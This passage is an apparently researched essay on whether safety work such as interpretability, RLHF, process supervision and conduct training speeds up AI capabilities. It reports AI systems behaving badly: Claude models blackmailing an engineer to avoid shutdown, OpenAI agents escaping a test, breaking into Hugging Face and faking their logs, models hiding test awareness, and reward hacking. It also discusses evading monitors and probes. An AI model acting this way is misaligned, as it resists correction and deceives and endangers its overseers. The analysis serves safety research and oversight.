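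They recommended showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first. They considered basic insights into how neural networks function the riskiest, because these could change how people design and train models. Probes carry less risk, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little.

Nate Soares went further in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported interpretability research but wanted researchers to keep private anything that could significantly advance the most capable models. They would share it only within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use it for that purpose. He accepted that this would slow the research down.

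One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argued that publishing must help interpretability more than capabilities, because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities. Another quoted an argument that tools get better when thousands of engineers use them and complain about them. The person quoted would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could look inside their models by then. If losing a year adds one percentage point of risk, losing six months is worthwhile only if the tools reduce risk by more than half a point.

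A third commenter thought interpretability was harmless only because it did not yet work well. He wanted to understand models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and expected that anyone who could do that would also know how to build much stronger models. Nanda agreed that the benefits for safety and capabilities would probably rise together, but he opposed secrecy because the field still had much to learn. He thought researchers should mostly avoid projects that would be harmful to publish.

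Nobody has yet reached the level of understanding that worried Soares, so the case for publishing ordinary results still looks stronger. His network would suit a rare discovery about how to train models far more cheaply. An AI company that keeps such a discovery to itself isn't following his advice, because the company can still use the discovery to build a stronger model.

Detectors need a different rule. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that publishing them could amount to "leaking the alignment test set", since companies might train their models to pass. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing the method while keeping some of their probes and test examples private.

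### What audits have gained

Interpretability has helped auditors find things that ordinary tests missed. *AI safety at the frontier* (2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which teams tried to discover a goal that researchers had trained a model to conceal. A team that could only send the model messages failed. The researchers later found that the most effective techniques were studying the model's features and searching its training data. But the other teams had the training data too, so the experiment doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

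Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of bad behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become much better at recognising the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the feature for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. This only partly corrected for test awareness, so the true rate could have been higher. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't write this down.

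Auditors can also use these tools to check whether a safeguard does what its developers think. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A company that knew this would be less willing to trust such a method to make a model safe to give away.

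But no company in these cases publicly canceled or delayed a release because of what it found in a model's activations. Anthropic released both Claude models, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after behavioral tests. In February 2026 Nanda still considered the interpretability in Anthropic's safety reports "experimental and non-load-bearing", and said he didn't trust any existing lie detector.

Interpretability was also missing from the investigation of that year's most serious known incident. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what the agents wrote and did. The agents had tried to edit these records, and METR judged that about 7% of those it evaluated contained successful fakes, all of them small. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched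 METR's 91-page report and found no mention of interpretability or activations. The investigators also couldn't ask the main model questions afterwards. OpenAI said that its existing monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

Text searches also found the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. The widest search covered about 481 million records. Anthropic's test partner had told the models they were in a simulation, then mistakenly connected them to the internet. Interpretability is more useful for finding out whether the models believed they were in a simulation.

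Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch bad intentions that models don't write down, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It made this change partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier.

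The shift also changes the risks. A team that builds monitors is less likely to discover a better architecture than a team trying to explain everything a model does, but developers can more easily use the monitors as training rewards.

### Sorting three kinds of tool

The table applies the tests for helpful acceleration to a tool auditors use to read activations, a method for steering a model, and a probe that supplies rewards in training.

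| | Auditing tool | Steering method | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could it make models more capable?** | Only if engineers act on what they learn | Usually not, though it can unlock answers the model would refuse | Yes, by scoring qualities that are otherwise hard to score |
| **Would others build it soon?** | Less likely, because it has few customers | Simple versions already exist | Likely if it makes products better |
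| **What decision could change?** | Whether to release or retrain a model | How far to trust a test result | Which behaviour to reward |
| **How could it do harm?** | It could give false reassurance | Attackers could switch off safeguards | The model could learn to hide |
| **Likely effect** | Helpful if developers keep it out of training | Helpful inside a company, riskier for models that anyone can download | Depends on the detector and the incentives |

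The case for the auditing tool is the strongest. It can reveal problems that don't show in a model's answers, and most interpretability research doesn't need frontier models, so this research gives companies little reason to build stronger ones. The tool's weakness is that finding a problem doesn't determine what a company will do about it. A company should therefore say beforehand how it would respond if, for example, removing a model's awareness that it is being tested raised its rate of bad behaviour from 0% to 8%.

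Using steering to test models is acceptable as long as the testers check that subtracting a feature hasn't simply damaged the model. They can subtract random patterns of the same size and see whether behaviour gets just as bad. Publishing the exact feature that controls refusal in a widely available model is harder to defend, because it helps attackers immediately and the developer can't recall copies of the model.

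Interpretability tools need the most evidence when they are used as training signals. A probe that reduces false claims also makes a model more useful, so part of its benefit is to capabilities. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on its task. Developers could use these probes to monitor for bad behaviour, but using them as rewards could make agents more reliable and easier to sell, or better at cheating undetected.

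Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of lies in the relevant setting. They also advise keeping the model close to an honest starting point, avoiding methods that let it explore freely, and checking it with a separate monitor. The monitor matters most because the detector used in training can't show whether the model has learned to evade it. A developer with no other way to check for evasion should leave the detector out of training.

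## Training methods that began as safety research

Safety researchers also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers have used RLHF for years, whereas nobody yet knows how training on a model's activations will turn out. RLHF helped turn language models into popular products, so it is a good historical test of whether safety work can be worth the acceleration it causes.

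### How RLHF changed GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, retrained it in three steps with the help of 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
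2. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

They called the result InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often in tasks such as summarising (21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3), but it was no less biased.

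InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, though the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. Judged by those tests alone, RLHF had no capabilities externality. If RLHF brought AGI closer, it did so mainly by making language models easier to use and sell.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had never expected RLHF to solve alignment, because people can't always judge whether an AI's action is good, and a model might behave well only until it can do serious harm. He wanted to build the simple version, see how it failed, and then try more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers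 he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what might go wrong afterwards.

He thought the acceleration was small. He wrote that imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. He also thought safety researchers' share of progress should be small, because they were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up.

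Avoiding RLHF would also have left an overhang. People would have underestimated language models for longer, then invested more suddenly once they realized their mistake. Christiano expected this to cancel most of the delay's benefit, which implies a payback fraction above one half. He compared holding RLHF back to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public would hate taxes more.

He later added a footnote guessing that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

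In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture conceded that something like RLHF might have come eventually, but denied that this is true of good ideas in general. A reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a lot. His team had worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and he thought others would have developed it once it was.

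On this account, safety researchers got RLHF years early while companies got it only slightly early, which is close to ideal for safety work. But the early years were less useful than they could have been. One participant in the discussion had expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up research seemed to need models better than GPT-3, so safety researchers could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF.

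### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it deserved at least half the credit. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

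Christiano gave more credit to the free, simple chat page and to people's surprise at how good language models had become. He expected a model trained to imitate good conversations would have produced a similar reaction. He also thought people would have noticed the progress by GPT-4's release at the latest, three and a half months after ChatGPT's. If so, ChatGPT brought investment forward by a few months but didn't create all of it.

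Neither of the natural comparisons available in early 2023 settled the question. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate model outputs that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 against a reward model, as it had with InstructGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. But the training data may also have differed, and text-davinci-002 already depended on human ratings, so it doesn't show what OpenAI could have built without them.

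The other comparison was with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which treated users so aggressively that Habryka called it "economically unviable". He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, though this was another writer's guess. A critic replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't. Another commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only a little but prevent many terrible ones. That would fit both comparisons, and a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about its worst answers.

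Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once they compared figures. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted this, but they still disagreed about how much sooner AGI would come. The last column of the table assumes that each lost year of preparation adds one percentage point of risk.

| What caused the acceleration | Whose guess | AGI comes sooner by | Added risk |
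|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and language models | Christiano | A few days | About 0.01 points |
| ChatGPT's release | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.02 to 0.08 points |
| ChatGPT's release | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks | 0.15 to 0.31 points |

Habryka's guess was higher mainly because he thought money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment. If RLHF deserves half the credit, then by his guess it caused four to eight weeks of acceleration, or 0.08 to 0.15 points of added risk. RLHF would have been worth that only if having it early removed more risk than it added, and neither of them quantified the benefit.

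Weeks of acceleration may also be the wrong measure of the harm. Habryka worried more that ChatGPT had brought Microsoft and Google into the race, because he considered them less careful than the existing leaders and expected them to make regulation harder. Another reader thought the sudden progress might instead frighten the public into supporting regulation.

### Rewarding each step of reasoning

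A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Outcome supervision, which checks only final answers, would reward this. Process supervision checks every step and would mark the crossing out as a mistake.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on only the final answer. They had a version of GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and people labelled about 800,000 of the steps. A reward model learned to estimate the chance that each step was right, and the researchers multiplied these chances to score the whole solution. For example, a solution with ten steps, each 98% likely to be right, scores 0.82. If one of those steps is only 30% likely to be right, the score falls to 0.25.

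They then used the reward model to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. Given 1,860 attempts per problem, it picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts each, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

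Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision was also safer, because it rewards reasoning that people approve of and makes the reasoning easier to follow. They wrote that it had a negative "alignment tax", meaning that making a model safer this way improved its performance instead of reducing it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* qualified this claim with "at least in the math domain", and OpenAI hoped the result would lead more developers to adopt the method.

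But the experiment tested only accuracy. Lightman and colleagues used the reward model to choose between solutions, and deliberately didn't use it to train the model that wrote them. They had evidence that process supervision picked better answers, but only an argument that it would make a model behave better. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had found that process supervision reduced faulty reasoning on easier problems, with about the same accuracy as outcome supervision.

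Other researchers saw the same work mainly as a way to make existing models more capable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) included it in a survey of such methods and put the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%.

### What reasoning models took from it

The clearest link between process supervision and later reasoning models is the people who worked on both. OpenAI lists 21 "foundational contributors" to o1, its first reasoning model, and four of them were among the ten people who wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In a July 2023 talk on OpenAI's forum, Hunter Lightman said the work came from a team called MathGen, which was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. Process supervision was therefore only partly safety research to begin with. *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, a 2025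 TechCrunch article, reports that people now consider MathGen instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models. One of the team's members told Scientific American that it later helped build a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

There is much less evidence that o1 used the technique itself. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman said he had spent most of his time at OpenAI on mathematics and had helped build several "bespoke systems" for it. The method behind o1 then scored higher than all of them. Brown said much of the research in the years before o1 hadn't worked out.

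The dates also suggest that the two lines of work overlapped. *Let's Verify Step by Step* came out in May 2023, and Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI got its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. The teams could have shared ideas before publication. OpenAI has also revealed little about how it trained o1, so it may have rewarded individual steps in some way.

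DeepSeek tried process rewards for its R1 model and gave them up, for reasons summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Outside tidy mathematics problems, it is hard to define a step or judge whether one is correct. A model trained against another model's judgement of its steps also learns to exploit the judging model's mistakes. DeepSeek therefore rewarded correct final answers when it trained R1 to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes a later round of training that used human preferences to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

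DeepSeek's R1 appeared about four months after the first version of OpenAI's o1, which RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* calls surprisingly fast. It says the kind of training used for these models became practical only with models from about 2024 onwards, because earlier ones weren't good enough. If so, earlier work on process supervision probably didn't bring reasoning models forward by much for most developers. But DeepSeek knew that OpenAI had succeeded, so the four months don't show how long DeepSeek would have taken to find the method without that knowledge.

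The safety argument for process supervision doesn't apply to the training that replaced it. *o1 is a bad idea* points out that o1's training rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, which could include a private language that people can't read. But reasoning models have had some safety benefits. For example, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching them the text of the company's safety rules and training them to think about the rules before they answer.

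*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that methods which make AI both safer and more capable would be better than safety methods that put companies at a disadvantage, but warns against presenting ordinary capability gains as safety. The capability advantage of a safer method can also be temporary. Process supervision had a negative alignment tax compared with outcome supervision as Lightman and colleagues used it in 2023. Once developers found a way to get better results by rewarding final answers, insisting on human-approved steps would have reduced performance, so the commercial reason to use the safer method disappeared.

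### Training aimed at conduct

Anthropic's work on blackmail began with fictional tests in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, which hadn't taught the models how to behave when they could use tools and act for themselves.

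The obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI behaving well in invented dilemmas much like the tests, but this helped surprisingly little. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
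| Dilemmas like the tests, with the AI behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests, even though the AI in the advice conversations only talked to a user and never had to act. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

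In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced bad behaviour in the tests but not in a broader audit, so it could hide a problem that was still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. This supports the old objection that RLHF covers up problems. Christiano had answered that researchers could still study models without RLHF, but that doesn't help a company that trusts the improved test score.

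Anthropic has used the newer methods in every model since Opus 4.5. That is a better record than most safety research, though the company was testing its own models. Kutasov and colleagues say that the methods won't stop a model from learning to cheat if other training rewards cheating, and that their audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in situations they didn't test. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models.

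Training a model on advice about ethical dilemmas wouldn't obviously make it better at designing AI experiments. The work may bring in some money, since an agent that customers can trust with their email is easier to sell, but this seems a much smaller acceleration than a new way to train reasoning. It also fits Christiano's standard that improving RLHF doesn't automatically count as alignment research, and that researchers should be able to say which important failure their work addresses.

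### What companies would have adopted anyway

Companies adopted RLHF because people preferred the results, so safety researchers didn't need to persuade them. Developing it early mainly meant that they got it sooner. Suppose a method makes the whole field 5% faster once companies use it. If safety researchers bring it forward by three months, AGI comes about five days sooner. If they bring it forward by three years, AGI comes about 55 days sooner. If each lost year adds one point of risk, the method adds about 0.01 points in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

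The safety benefit depends on timing in the same way. A three-year head start is valuable if researchers use it to find and fix problems before companies depend on the method. If the models are too weak for that research, as they apparently were for debate, the head start may do more harm than good. Anyone developing a useful method for safety reasons should therefore ask what they could learn from it before companies would have discovered the method themselves.

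Companies may also adopt the useful part of a method and drop the safe part. They wanted models that reasoned well, and rewarding correct answers was enough to get them. Similarly, a company worried about bad press could have trained its models only on the blackmail tests. Anthropic would probably have done something about blackmail anyway, so the work in *Teaching Claude Why* made the most difference by replacing a fix that only looked good with one that worked in more situations.

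The size of these differences is still mostly guesswork. Nobody knows when another company would have developed RLHF, or whether a chatbot trained only by imitation would have attracted as many users in 2022. OpenAI could answer part of the second question by training a version of the model behind ChatGPT on good conversations alone and letting people compare it with the original. That would measure how much RLHF improved the product, but it couldn't show how Google and Microsoft would have reacted to a slightly worse one.
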